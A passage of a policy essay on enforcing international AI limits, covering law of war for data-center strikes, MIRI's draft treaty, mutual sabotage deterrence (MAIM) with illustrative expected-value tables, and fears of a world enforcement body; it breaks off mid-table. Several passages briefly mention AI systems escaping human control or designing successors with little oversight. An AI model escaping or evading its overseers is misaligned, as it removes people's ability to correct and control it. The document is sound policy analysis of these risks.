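Lawyers also dispute whether data is an "object". The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential study of the law on cyber operations, reports that most of its experts thought it was not, because nobody can see or touch it. On that view, someone who wiped a country's tax records without damaging any equipment would not have attacked a civilian object. The ICRC and others argue that this gives essential digital records less protection than the paper files they replaced.

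Whether data counts as an object would affect an AI treaty in two ways. If it does, an attacker must count customers' lost files as civilian damage. An AI model, which is also data, could then become a military objective if an army used it, and deleting it could be a lawful attack. UNIDIR raises the same possibility for other data in shared data centers.

The owner of a data center damaged in a lawful attack may receive no compensation. *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel 2026) cites a 1923 ruling against a British telegraph company whose cables the US Navy had cut during its war with Spain. The company's agreements with Spain required it to carry official messages, and the tribunal held that the United States owed no compensation for a legitimate act of war. Abuwasel expects cloud companies to be denied compensation too. An AI developer with no military customers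 would have a stronger claim, because the ruling depended on the telegraph company's ties to the enemy.

### A company training a dangerous model in peacetime

Just Security, UNIDIR, and Moffet and Travers discuss data centers that might serve an army in a war. None considers a company that trains a dangerous model for ordinary customers in peacetime, so the law on attacking such a company's data center must be inferred from the general rules.

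Such a site does not obviously contribute to military action. No army uses it, and until the coalition attacks there is no fighting for it to affect. The United States takes a broader view than most countries and also targets things that sustain an enemy's war effort. It bombed oil facilities and tanker trucks that earned money for the Islamic State. Its lawyers might apply the same reasoning to an AI company that paid for a large part of an enemy's war, but only if the war had already begun.

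Expected future use could make the site a target, but only if that use is close to certain. The site might qualify if the company had signed a contract to train a model for its country's air force. The possibility that the air force will one day buy a general-purpose model is not enough, since that is true of nearly every capable model. The possibility that the model will escape human control is not enough either, because "purpose" refers to what people intend to do with an object, and nobody intends for the model to escape.

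A training site also stops being a lawful target once the training is finished. According to Just Security, a data center is not a target merely because a company trained a military model there before the war. If the army runs the finished model elsewhere, a lawful attack on the model would have to target the site where it runs.

Lawyers use "military advantage" to mean weakening the enemy's operations or improving one's own, so preventing human extinction would not obviously qualify, even though it would be an enormous benefit. The coalition could argue that a superintelligence might destroy its armed forces along with everyone else, so stopping it would protect them. That is a very broad reading of "military", and the advantage would still have to be definite, which is hard to show for a danger that experts dispute.

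Oddly, a commander may weigh the destruction of a radar station against civilian deaths but may not weigh the survival of humanity against them. There is a good reason for this restriction. If a more important cause allowed more targets, the side most convinced of its cause would have the fewest limits, and most governments that go to war believe or claim that they are preventing something terrible.

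| Site | Probably a lawful target? |
|---|---|
| An army runs its targeting software there during a war | Yes |
| A company is training a model there under contract to an army at war | Yes, if the army is almost certain to use it |
| A company trained an army's model there last year and now runs only a shopping site | No |
| A government is training a model there to disable a rival's nuclear forces | Probably, though the rival still needs a legal right to use force |
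| A company is training a general-purpose model there in peacetime | No |

The researchers at a commercial laboratory are civilians too. Killing them might delay the project longer than destroying its chips would, but the law forbids attacking civilians unless they are taking a direct part in the fighting, and writing code for a commercial model would not qualify.

Scher and colleagues mention that another agreement might treat AI data centers as military facilities because of the threat they could pose. The legal test depends on what each site does or will do, so that label alone would not make a site a lawful target. If the host country's army took over the sites, the country would also have to avoid putting them near densely populated areas. MIRI's draft deliberately allows data centers near cities, partly because Scher and colleagues expect others could shut one down without much harm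 to bystanders.

### Sites near nuclear power stations

Article 56 of the protocol prohibits attacks on dams, dykes and nuclear power stations, even if they are military objectives, when the attack may release radiation or floodwater and cause severe civilian losses. The same protection covers other military objectives nearby. It ends only if the power station or the nearby site gives "regular, significant and direct support" to military operations and an attack is the only feasible way to stop that support.

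This matters for data centers beside nuclear plants, such as the Sberbank site that Ukraine hit in October and a campus in Pennsylvania that Amazon bought in 2024. Whether the Ukrainian strike broke Article 56 depends first on whether it could have released radiation. A drone that hits an empty building is unlikely to do so, but a stray one might damage the plant's cooling or outside power supply.

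A coalition could not lawfully bomb a reactor to cut off power to a commercial training run if the attack risked such a release. The run would not be supporting military operations, so the exception would not apply. Gas-fired power stations lack this special protection, but they are still civilian objects unless they meet the ordinary test for a military objective.

The United States has not joined the protocol and does not accept Article 56 as binding custom. The ICRC recognizes a weaker customary rule, which requires only "particular care" to avoid a release. The proportionality rule would still apply, and it would rule out most strikes that risked a nuclear accident.

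### How MIRI's clause compares

Article XII of Scher and colleagues' treaty requires attackers to limit civilian harm only "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". MIRI's 2026 summary omits that qualification, which makes the duty sound stricter than it is.

"Wherever practical" is close to the legal standard, because the law requires only feasible precautions and lets commanders consider whether the mission will succeed. The clause improves on existing law in one respect by mentioning essential services, whose loss does not always count as harm under the law of war.

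Under the law of war, an attacker must give up an attack if the only way to destroy the target would cause excessive civilian harm. The words "subject to mission requirements" in MIRI's clause could let the mission override that rule. Article XII separately requires attacks to be "necessary and proportionate", but relative to the goal of preventing superintelligence, so almost any number of deaths would be proportionate if the alternative is extinction.

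Article XII also doesn't require the target to be a military objective. The drafters could add that all attacks must comply with the law of war, and a cautious government would probably insist on this. But that would rule out bombing most commercial AI projects, which are among the main things the treaty is meant to stop. The drafters would have to either limit armed attacks to military projects or persuade states to accept a new exception to one of the oldest protections for civilians.

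Other methods could avoid the difficulty. The protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", so destroying chips with the host government's consent would not be an attack. Sabotage that corrupts a training run without breaking equipment may also fall outside the definition, although lawyers disagree about whether stopping a system from working counts as an attack. A coalition that wanted to obey the law of war would therefore have good reason to try sabotage before bombing a data center.

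## Would mutual threats of sabotage work better than a central authority?

Covert sabotage raises fewer legal problems than an airstrike, and Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect governments to use it. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang was running the data company Scale AI when they published the idea. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear standoff known as mutual assured destruction. It needs no central authority because each rival can already sabotage the others' AI projects.

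### The argument and the ladder of threats

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, reduce the argument to four steps:

1. The first country with superintelligence could dominate the rest, perhaps even those with nuclear weapons.
2. A rival would rather risk war than accept that.
3. The leading country would rather slow down than fight.
4. Both therefore hold back.

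Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that a developer may lose control of its AI systems if it lets them design their own successors with little human oversight. Friendly countries would share this fear, because a loss of control would threaten the developer's allies as well as its enemies.

A worried government would start with espionage, which it would be doing anyway. It would then secretly degrade the rival's training runs, move on to open cyberattacks, and eventually fire missiles at the data centers. Beyond that, it could threaten things unrelated to AI. Escalating gradually gives the rival chances to back down and lets the attacker see whether the milder methods have worked.

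To keep this stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to explain the steps in advance, discuss which projects would provoke an attack, and accept checks such as chips that reveal their location and AI-assisted inspections. They also want them to avoid fortifying their projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. That is a lot to ask, since a government would be deliberately leaving one of its most valuable assets exposed. But there is a precedent in the 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, which limited their defenses against each other's missiles so that neither could hope to attack and escape retaliation.

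The data center attacks of 2026 have made this harder to repeat because they gave governments an innocent reason to bury their computers. Burying the computers also protects them from sabotage.

### Does it already describe the world?

Hendrycks and colleagues claim that MAIM already describes the position of the AI powers. A defender of the paper, replying under Wildeford and Delaney's essay, takes this to mean that states can already spy on and cripple any rival project that needs a huge concentration of computers, and would have reason to do so if the rival pulled far ahead. The defender distinguishes this claim from the paper's recommendation that states keep such projects vulnerable as technology changes.

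The data center attacks of 2026 do little to test the first claim, because none of the attackers was trying to hold back a rival's AI. MIRI, the institute behind the draft treaty, asked in *Refining MAIM* (2025) why nobody had yet observed threats or sabotage of this kind, apart from export controls. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that governments regard training a model as normal business and bombing a data center as unacceptable.

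Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja answered the critics in a September 2025 article in AI Frontiers. They think intelligence agencies and military hackers need little excuse to prepare such attacks, and that attitudes will change as officials understand the stakes. Some sabotage could already be under way unnoticed, since training runs can also fail for innocent reasons. But a threat can't deter a government that doesn't know about it, so secret preparations would not amount to the regime Hendrycks and his colleagues describe.

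### Where to draw the line

They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research in which perhaps thousands of AIs develop the next generation with little human involvement. Hendrycks expects this to take months and to be visible to a rival.

MIRI thinks that line comes much too late. An AI that writes ordinary software well can probably help with AI research too, and the share of research that AIs do may rise smoothly, so there may be no clear moment when a company crosses the line. Developers often cannot predict what a new model will be able to do, and they can improve it after training. A foreign spy has to judge the model's abilities from a distance. Wildeford and Delaney contrast this with a nuclear attack, which a government can recognize and usually see coming.

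The two sides also disagree about how quickly a recursion could produce superintelligence. David Abecassis, who helped draft MIRI's treaty, fears it could take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years. If Abecassis is right, a rival might not learn of the recursion until it had finished, and the dispute over the red line's wording would hardly matter.

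Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive, and no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid, though this may also be because nobody has had a strong enough reason to try. Wildeford and Delaney use the same nuclear threat against MAIM, pointing out that a Chinese government planning a cyberattack on an American AI project would have to worry about nuclear retaliation. If vague threats protect the power grid, they should also help to protect American data centers, so the example supports MAIM's critics at least as much as its defenders.

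Another problem is that inspections and the threat of sabotage depend on each other. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using the threat to demand inspections, but MIRI objects that the threat requires a line that outsiders can monitor, which they could do only with the inspections. A government could get around this by threatening other targets, such as ordinary industry, until the rival let inspectors in, but this would look a lot like blackmail.

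MIRI would therefore draw the line earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering them into large clusters. Chip factories and data centers are much easier to observe by satellite than a model's capabilities. But the world would also give up, or wait longer for, the benefits of advanced AI. An early line is also harder to draw now that companies have built very large clusters, because it is usually harder to make a government give something up than to stop it from starting.

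### Sabotage that only delays

An ideal threat would convince a government that its project was bound to fail, but MIRI doubts that sabotage can do this. If someone corrupts a training run, the developer can restore an earlier saved copy. Stuxnet probably affected only about 11 percent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. AI chips may be of different makes and belong to different companies. Their owners can also cut the power when they notice an attack.

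MIRI also draws on two tabletop exercises, in which people act out a race between governments. The American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, and both kept developing AI, but more slowly. According to the essay, even missile strikes had not yet stopped the work in any game observed. The games reflect what the players believe about sabotage, so they are weak evidence of its real effects. But in a quantitative model of attacks on American and Chinese computing, even extensive attacks also only delay AI development, by roughly one to five years, and a government can recover part of the loss by taking over the surviving chips.

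*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a commentary for the research organization RAND, raises the sharper objection that a government loses its AI program whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and gets attacked. It may as well carry on and hope that the attack fails.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a government that carries on would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research. They add that it might choose safer methods if rivals tied their threats to the riskiest ones. And if it refused all negotiation while rivals raised the pressure, the rivals would have good evidence of its intentions. This reply is partly right, because a cautious leader might not want to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a program and then lose it. But a leader who expects the winner to rule the world will not care much about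 the money. To deter that leader, rivals would have to threaten something beyond the AI program, and MIRI thinks the regime would become most dangerous at that point.

### When an attack pays

An earlier calculation weighed extinction against nuclear war. A government that is considering sabotage would also count the direct cost of the attack, and it may fear a rival's control of the world as much as an accident. Suppose:

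- *p* is the chance that the project ends in disaster for the attacker if nobody stops it.
- *L* is the loss from that disaster.
- *s* is the chance that the attack prevents it.
- *c* is the direct cost of attacking.
- *q* is the chance that the attack starts a war.
- *W* is the loss from that war.

If the government does nothing, its expected loss is *p* × *L*. If it attacks, its expected loss is *c* + *q* × *W* + (1 − *s*) × *p* × *L*, where the last term is included because a failed attack leaves the risk of disaster unchanged. Attacking is therefore better if *s* × *p* × *L* is greater than *c* + *q* × *W*.

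If *L* and *W* are both 100, *c* is 1, *q* is 0.1 and *s* is 0.5, the right side is 1 + 10 = 11 and the left side is 50 × *p*. The attack is then worthwhile if *p* is above 0.22. These numbers are invented to illustrate which assumptions matter most.

| Assumption | The attack pays if *p* is above |
|---|---|
| Missile strike, with the values above | 0.22 |
| The strike is half as likely to succeed | 0.44 |
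| War would be twice as bad as the disaster | 0.42 |
| War is three times as likely | 0.62 |
| The strike has only one chance in ten of success | Never pays |
| Covert cyberattack: 20% chance of success, 1% chance of war | 0.10 |

The last row helps explain why a government would start with cyber sabotage. Sabotage is worth trying at a much lower level of alarm than a missile strike, although it will probably fail. With these values, a strike becomes the better choice only when *p* passes 0.30.

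Wildeford and Delaney suspect that Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. In that case *W* is larger than *L*, and the threat of a strike is less believable. RAND researchers have looked at the opposite case and, according to the newsletter Import AI, found preventive attack most likely when leaders believe that human-level AI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, particularly if they expect the country that builds it first to keep its lead. *Superintelligence Strategy* encourages some of these beliefs. Governments that accepted its account would take each other's threats more seriously, but would also be more willing to carry out their own.

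### How rivals misread each other

Suppose the United States is training a model and China is watching. American officials trust their engineers and know their government does not plan to attack anyone, so they put *p* at 0.05, while Chinese officials put it at 0.4.

The Americans use their own estimate and calculate that China would gain 0.5 × 0.05 × 100 = 2.5 from a strike and lose 11, so they decide that China is bluffing and continue. With China's estimate the gain is 20, so China attacks.

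China may have made the same mistake. It put the chance of war at 0.1 because it assumed the Americans would see that it attacked out of fear. But the Americans saw nothing for China to fear, so they concluded that it wanted to overtake them, which made them far more likely to hit back. If the real chance of war was 0.3, China's expected loss from the attack was 31 and its gain was 20, so by its own reckoning it should have waited.

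Hendrycks and Khoja think small early attacks can prevent such misunderstandings by showing the other side that it has crossed a line. Such an attack might have corrected the American mistake. But they also argue that MAIM does not require anyone to know who carried out the sabotage. An anonymous attack can delay a project, and the general risk of one may discourage investment. But the victim cannot learn from an anonymous attack whose line it has crossed, and if its engineers blame a faulty cooling system, it will not learn that there was a line at all.

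Fortification can also provoke a strike. Suppose China puts *p* at 0.3 and learns that the United States is moving its chips underground, which will cut the chance of a successful strike from 0.5 to 0.3. A strike today would gain China 15 and lose it 11. After the move, it would gain only 9 and still lose 11. China would therefore have to strike now or not at all, even though the Americans were only trying to protect themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues have good reason to discourage fortification, but a government that expects sabotage will want to fortify anyway.

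### The proposal to plan for strikes on China

In August 2026, Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama White House, published a report on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match humans at a wide variety of tasks. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, describes the report as "suggesting military strikes". TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* attributes the advice in its headline to Stokes.

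In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Stokes recommends that officials run an exercise to work out when and how the United States could try to prevent a Chinese AGI. TechRadar quotes him calling missiles and bombs the "most dangerous" option, with the greatest risk of escalation. He thought cyber sabotage might not provoke large-scale retaliation.

Stokes discussed preventive strikes on the data centers that would train a Chinese AGI. The headlines exaggerate his position, but at an online event in early September he did say that the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and others should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such strikes. Officials would also have to choose targets and weapons and estimate the likelihood of a general war. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group in Washington, called the idea of bombing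 data centers over their possible future use "the height of recklessness".

Stokes himself cautions that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a country would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons or influence, and might fail. If a Chinese AGI would harm the United States only a fifth as much as a war with China, *L* is 20, and with the other values unchanged no estimate of *p* would justify the strike. He also warns that nobody may be able to tell when a country has reached AGI. An exercise might teach officials how little they would know when deciding whether to strike, but it could also make a strike look like an ordinary, already planned option.

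Under MAIM, the United States would have to accept that its own projects are open to attack and hold back for that reason, whereas none of Stokes's nine recommendations would limit American development. A Chinese official who read them could reasonably conclude that the United States meant to stop China and continue its own work. But Stokes also recommends talks with China that include AGI, and an exercise that included the Chinese side's choices might show why those talks matter.

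### Refusing to be vulnerable

The United States could also reject MAIM altogether. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which it would threaten massive retaliation for any sabotage, fortify its projects and hide how advanced they were. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without firm understandings between the rivals, and it would preserve the chance of an outright American victory. If both countries chose this strategy, each would be racing to advance its own fortified projects without being able to see how advanced the other's were.

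*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the AI industry more resilient, so that American progress could continue despite attacks. The idea comes from the nuclear rivalry, which became more stable once each superpower could absorb a first strike. In the calculation above, resilience lowers *s*. Rivals gain less from attacking, and a government that no longer fears losing everything to a surprise strike can wait.

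Making AI projects resilient to attack helps if the danger is a war over AI. But if a developer loses control of its AI, outsiders cannot stop a project that can survive any attack. The choice between resilience and mutual vulnerability therefore depends on which disaster a government thinks is more likely, and rivals may disagree about that.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances, as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Assurances could lower the rival's estimate of *p* without any threats. Verbal assurances would not be enough, because a government that planned to dominate the world would offer the same ones.

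### Sabotage or a council

Under MAIM, the most alarmed government decides whether to attack, so mistaken attacks are more likely than if several governments had to agree. Suppose three governments are watching a project and judge it independently. Each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging a harmless project dangerous and a 70 percent chance of recognizing a dangerous one.

| Who must be convinced | Chance that a harmless project is attacked | Chance that a dangerous project is attacked |
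|---|---|---|
| Any one government | 14% | 97% |
| Two of the three | 0.7% | 78% |
| All three | 0.01% | 34% |

Real governments would often rely on the same satellite pictures and rumors, so they would often make the same mistakes, and the gaps between the rows would shrink. If the government running the project sat on the council and had a veto, the last row would fall to zero for both kinds of project. There would still be a trade-off between missed projects and mistaken attacks. Someone who expects a missed project to kill everyone might accept 14 percent, but someone who thinks each mistaken attack could start a nuclear war would not.

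A treaty gains the benefit shown in the lower rows only if its members vote before they attack. MIRI's draft does not require a vote, so it belongs in the top row with MAIM. It does add a numerical limit, inspectors and a review after the attack. These should reduce false alarms, because a government is less likely to misjudge a site that its own inspectors have visited.

MAIM inherently disadvantages weak states. A country with no missiles and few hackers can't threaten anyone else's project, while any great power can sabotage that country's project. The 15-member council in MIRI's earlier draft would at least give some smaller countries a vote, and a treaty could offer them supervised access to computing in return for restraint.

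Russia is a different case because it is weak in AI but has nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country like this might choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. They see this as a danger of any race to superintelligence, and one that MAIM would reduce by keeping projects visible and open to milder attacks. A treaty that gave Russia access to inspection reports would reduce the danger further, if Russia believed the reports.

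An attack is also more likely to lead to war when the attacker is a competitor, because the victim will suspect that the attacker wanted to get ahead and only pretended to be afraid. A prior finding by a council that included neutral countries would make that suspicion harder to sustain, though a nuclear power might still retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves liken MAIM to the American campaign against Iran's nuclear program. By the end of 2026, that campaign had led to a second war and the loss of most of the inspectors' access, so the comparison is weak support for MAIM.

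Mutual threats of sabotage would concentrate power less than a central authority would, because they create no new army and leave existing forces divided among rivals. They would also preserve the present balance between the great powers for as long as they worked. Wildeford and Delaney consider this a drawback for the United States if it hoped to use AI to make the world more democratic, though a Chinese government would presumably welcome it.

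If the United States and China could agree on a limit and let inspectors in, a treaty would be better on most of these points. MAIM is a fragile fallback, but its main strength is that its basic form needs no agreement, so it may be the only one of the two available.

### Could threats lead to a treaty?

Hendrycks and Khoja see MAIM as a route to a treaty. They doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt without a way to catch and stop cheats. Governments that could already watch and disrupt each other would have some of that ability, and a strong reason to replace spying with inspections.

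The calculation gives them some support. If China puts *p* at 0.4, a strike gains it 20 and loses it 11. The United States can prevent the strike without removing the danger entirely. If inspections persuade China that *p* is 0.2, a strike gains only 10, which is less than the loss. Both countries would be better off with those inspections than with an attack, so a bargain is possible. But the United States might accept inspections this year and expel the inspectors next year, when its project was closer to completion and better protected. China would have to be confident that it could still act then.

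Threats got inspectors into Iraq, but they came from a far stronger coalition, and Iraq had little to threaten in return. Between equals, domestic politics may make a deal harder. Wildeford and Delaney note that American opponents could portray one as weakness or giving in to blackmail, even if it served the country's interests.

Fear of sabotage could also lead to a treaty that bans sabotage without limiting AI training. India and Pakistan promised in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear plants, and both went on to build nuclear weapons. The United States and China might similarly promise to leave each other's data centers alone. That would lower the risk of war, and a government mainly afraid of a surprise attack would welcome it. But it would also remove the threat that was supposed to restrain both countries, leaving them free to train whatever AI systems they liked.

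## Could a body armed to enforce AI limits become a danger itself?

Under mutual sabotage, the most alarmed government decides when to attack. A central authority could take that decision away from it, but an authority able to enforce its decisions against anyone would be frightening too. The argument against creating one has five premises:

1. A limit on AI must hold for every state, including the strongest, because a single project could cause the disaster.
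2. Some state may obey only if forced, so the enforcing body must be able to defeat the strongest state.
3. Forces that can do this can also overthrow governments, take territory or demand money.
4. No outsider could stop the body, because even the strongest state would lose to it.
5. Over enough years, someone who wants to misuse the forces will gain control of them.

If all five are true, the body would endanger everyone for as long as the ban lasted.

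The second premise is too strong. Ukraine shut down Russian data centers with drones even though it could not defeat Russia. But the two countries were already at war. A body that bombed an American or Chinese data center in peacetime would have to deter retaliation by a nuclear power, so it would probably need its own nuclear weapons, though it would not need the ability to occupy China. This also weakens the fourth premise, since the United States and China could still deter the body, although countries without nuclear weapons could not.

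The United Nations has nothing close to such a force. Its peacekeeping budget for the year to June 2025 was about $5.6 billion. In 2024, the United States spent about $997 billion on its military and China about $314 billion, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). At those rates, the American military spends the UN's annual peacekeeping budget in about two days, and the Chinese military in about a week.

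A nuclear arsenal is much cheaper than a full army, though. France spends roughly as much on its nuclear forces each year as the UN does on peacekeeping. Governments could therefore afford a body that even great powers would fear, but they have not wanted one.

### The older warnings

In the first supplement to "Perpetual Peace" (1795), the German philosopher Immanuel Kant preferred separate states, even with the constant risk of war, to a universal monarchy that had absorbed them all. He thought laws lose their force as the territory they cover grows, so a world monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and eventually collapse into anarchy. Kant wanted a league of free states that could not coerce its members. Such a league would be of little use against a government determined to train a forbidden model.

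The American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr doubted that a world government could work. Niebuhr (1942) described a split between idealists, who wanted a single government after the war, and realists, who saw the problem of power. In "The Illusion of World Government" (*Foreign Affairs*, April 1949), he argued that nobody can create a government by decree, because police can control lawbreakers only where most people already accept the law. He also argued in *World Community and World Government*, an essay republished in 2021, that governments "presuppose community" and can improve it but not create it. If a large part of the world rejected a limit on AI, the enforcing body would have to rule those people by force or fight them, even if its leaders had started with good intentions.

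Niebuhr also observed in 1949 that fear of a common enemy has often united peoples, while fear of each other has not. An uncontrollable AI might be such an enemy. But governments that mainly fear a rival's use of AI still fear each other, and they would have less of the shared loyalty that Niebuhr thought a government needs.

The political scientist Inis Claude compared three ways of managing power in *Power and International Relations* (1962): a balance of power between rivals, collective security, and world government. He later recalled in *The balance of power revisited* that each had devoted supporters who probably found his criticism offensive. *The Management of Power in the Changing United Nations* (Claude, 1961) defines power narrowly as the physical ability to kill, damage or coerce, and notes that states have very different amounts of it.

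Claude thought supporters of world government relied too much on a comparison with the police. Police arrest individuals, but a national government that faces a powerful region or social class usually has to bargain with it, and may face a civil war if the bargaining fails. James Madison raised this difficulty at the American constitutional convention in May 1787, saying that force against a state would look "more like a declaration of war, than an infliction of punishment".

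The American solution was to enforce federal law against individuals. A body enforcing AI limits could likewise arrest executives and confiscate a company's chips, which would often be enough if the host government cooperated. But if that government was running the project itself, the body's officers would face the country's army.

### A tyranny with no rivals

The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry *World Government* calls the fear of an oppressive world authority the "tyranny argument". Kant expected such a tyranny to collapse, but the economist Bryan Caplan feared in *The totalitarian threat* (2008) that it could last.

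Caplan argues that a totalitarian government survives only if each generation of leaders chooses successors who believe in the system. In a 2005 Econlib post, he explained that a totalitarian state with freer rivals must let its future leaders learn from them, or it falls behind. The contact demoralizes those leaders, and some of them, like Mikhail Gorbachev, end up dismantling the system. A world government would have no rivals to fall behind, so it could keep its future leaders ignorant of any alternative. The law professor Ilya Somin adds, in the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government*, that people harmed by a world government could not move away from it.

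In another post, on Econlib (2008), Caplan quotes his estimate of a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. In the chapter, he lowers this to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and raises it to 25 percent if only one country is left. He admits that these figures involve guesswork, but the large gap between them shows how much his estimate depends on whether other countries exist.

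That limits how far Caplan's argument applies to AI. A body that could only stop large training runs would leave nearly 200 countries with their own laws, economies and newspapers. The danger he describes would arise if the body went on to absorb those countries' other powers, or if someone used its weapons to conquer them.

In *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks* (2008), the sociologist James Hughes replied to such fears that anarchy has risks too. Caplan's figures allow a rough comparison. If a lasting world tyranny is half as bad as extinction, a 25 percent chance of it is as bad as a 12.5 percent chance of extinction. A true world government would then be worth creating only if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than 12.5 percentage points. Yudkowsky would accept that trade. Someone who puts the whole risk from AI at 10 percent should reject it, but might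 accept a narrower body that left countries independent.

### Why a long ban might need more force than a short one

In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that an indefinite AI pause would probably require something like a world government. He thought a country that broke the pause might become richer within a decade than the rest of the world combined. Governments have failed to get rid of tax havens, even though the rewards for defecting there are far smaller. He therefore expected a voluntary agreement to break down, and noted that creating a world government might mean war with countries that refused to join.

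The falling price of computing makes the problem worse. Barnett used an estimate of how much computing the human brain does to suggest that developers could eventually train a human-level AI with about 10²⁴ FLOP, the same figure as the ban threshold in MIRI's draft treaty. He put the cost of that much computing at about $1 million in 2023. The price of computing has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. If it goes on halving every two and a half years, the cost falls as follows:

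| Year | Cost of 10²⁴ FLOP | Who could pay |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $1,000,000 | A company or a rich university |
| 2033 | $62,500 | A small business |
| 2043 | $3,900 | Many households |
| 2053 | $240 | Nearly anyone in a rich country |

Inspectors can watch a few thousand large data centers, but they would have to watch private homes to enforce the same limit in 2043. Barnett considered an international ban that made hardware eleven times as expensive, but at this rate falling prices would cancel the increase in less than nine years. He concluded that only a global police state could plausibly maintain a pause for more than a few decades.

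MIRI's limits on chipmaking and research might keep prices from falling for a long time. But a body that polices research has to police what scientists write and tell each other, which most people consider free speech. The brain comparison is also speculative, and the dangerous amount of computing could be much higher or lower.

Governments might also abandon the ban before building a police state to preserve it. Barnett's argument would then be a reason to expect the ban to fail, and he accepts that people can read it this way. He also agrees that a global AI catastrophe would be worse than a global police state, and he would accept the police state if the catastrophe were clearly imminent. He thought the evidence in 2023 fell far short of showing that it was.

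The AI researcher Nora Belrose went further in *AI pause will likely backfire*, arguing that even an enforceable pause would do more harm than good because the global institutions it needed would make permanent tyranny too likely. *Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander's survey of the debate, describes a milder option in which governments would pause only until they had set up regulators, and would take hostile steps, such as restricting chip exports, only against countries that refused to cooperate. A pause of a few years would end while dangerous training still needed large, visible sites, so it would require far less surveillance than Barnett fears. Extending the pause for decades would gradually remove that advantage.

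### Bostrom's case for strong enforcement

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) makes a careful case for strong global enforcement in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that destroys civilization by default. He argues that if the urn contains one, civilization will probably be devastated unless governments become much better at stopping individuals from using it and at making each other cooperate.

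One of his examples is a weapon that lets whichever country attacks first escape retaliation. Each country might then attack because it fears the other will attack first. He sees a similar trap in a race to superintelligence, where the leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe AI and losing to someone more reckless.

Bostrom suggests a worldwide ban on the weapon, with inspections as intrusive as necessary. Alternatively, the global institution could keep its own nuclear weapons to deal with any country that tried to break out. He writes that a single superpower strong enough to impose the rules would also work, even if its methods were not fully legitimate.

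He acknowledges that a world government would be a single point of failure. If an extreme ideology or a special interest captured it, it might never allow anyone to try a better system, which would end political progress. It would also be more remote from ordinary people than national governments are, so it might drift from what they want. He writes separately that building a surveillance system in advance, even with no plan to use it fully, creates a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism".

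Bostrom does not judge whether the benefits outweigh these dangers. Readers often miss this. A commenter on the essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* complains that the essay treats positions Bostrom only analyzes as ones he advocates. Bostrom argues that the possibility of a black ball is an extra reason to want stronger enforcement, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true.

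He also argues against waiting until the danger is obvious. Everyone could see the danger of nuclear war, yet decades of negotiation achieved only limited disarmament. With a new technology, governments might have days to act. This is a good argument for setting up inspections and procedures early, since they take years to build and do little damage if they prove unnecessary. It is weaker as a case for giving the body nuclear weapons early, because they would be dangerous from the day it received them.

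Bostrom wants enforcement only for the gravest problems, and says the body need not be able to make states cooperate on anything else. A treaty can include that restriction, but it can't prevent the weapons from being usable for other purposes, since a missile that can reach a data center can also reach a parliament.

The economist James Yunker (2015), in *New Thinking on an Old Dream*, thinks good design could greatly reduce the risk of tyranny. In his plan for a world federation, members could keep their own armed forces and leave whenever they liked. Those rights would protect a country from an oppressive federation, but would equally protect a country that wanted to train a forbidden AI.

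### Does the agency need troops?

Supporters of an AI treaty can reply that a treaty does not require an army. MIRI's drafts give the agency none, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has inspected nuclear plants since the early 1960s without one. An agency of inspectors, engineers and lawyers could not conquer anybody, so this is a good answer to anyone who thinks every international AI agency is a step toward world tyranny.

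It does not settle what happens when a powerful state ignores the inspectors. Other states would then have to supply the force, and they would decide which orders to carry out and how far to go. UN members have often refused to lend troops for dangerous missions, and the United States and Britain relied on old UN authority over Iraq to wage a war that most of the Security Council did not support.

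A commentary published by FEE, an American free-market foundation, argues that a world police force would either frighten everyone into submission, making it the most extensive tyranny in history, or have to conduct military operations. It cites Korea as an example of a police force authorized by a coalition, though an operation like that is still a war for the people being bombed.

The choice between the body's own forces and borrowed ones is therefore a dilemma, and a compromise between them has problems too:

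| Forces available to the body | Could they enforce a limit on the United States or China? | Could they enforce it on a weak state? | Who could misuse them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own, stronger than any country's | Yes | Yes | Whoever controls the body |
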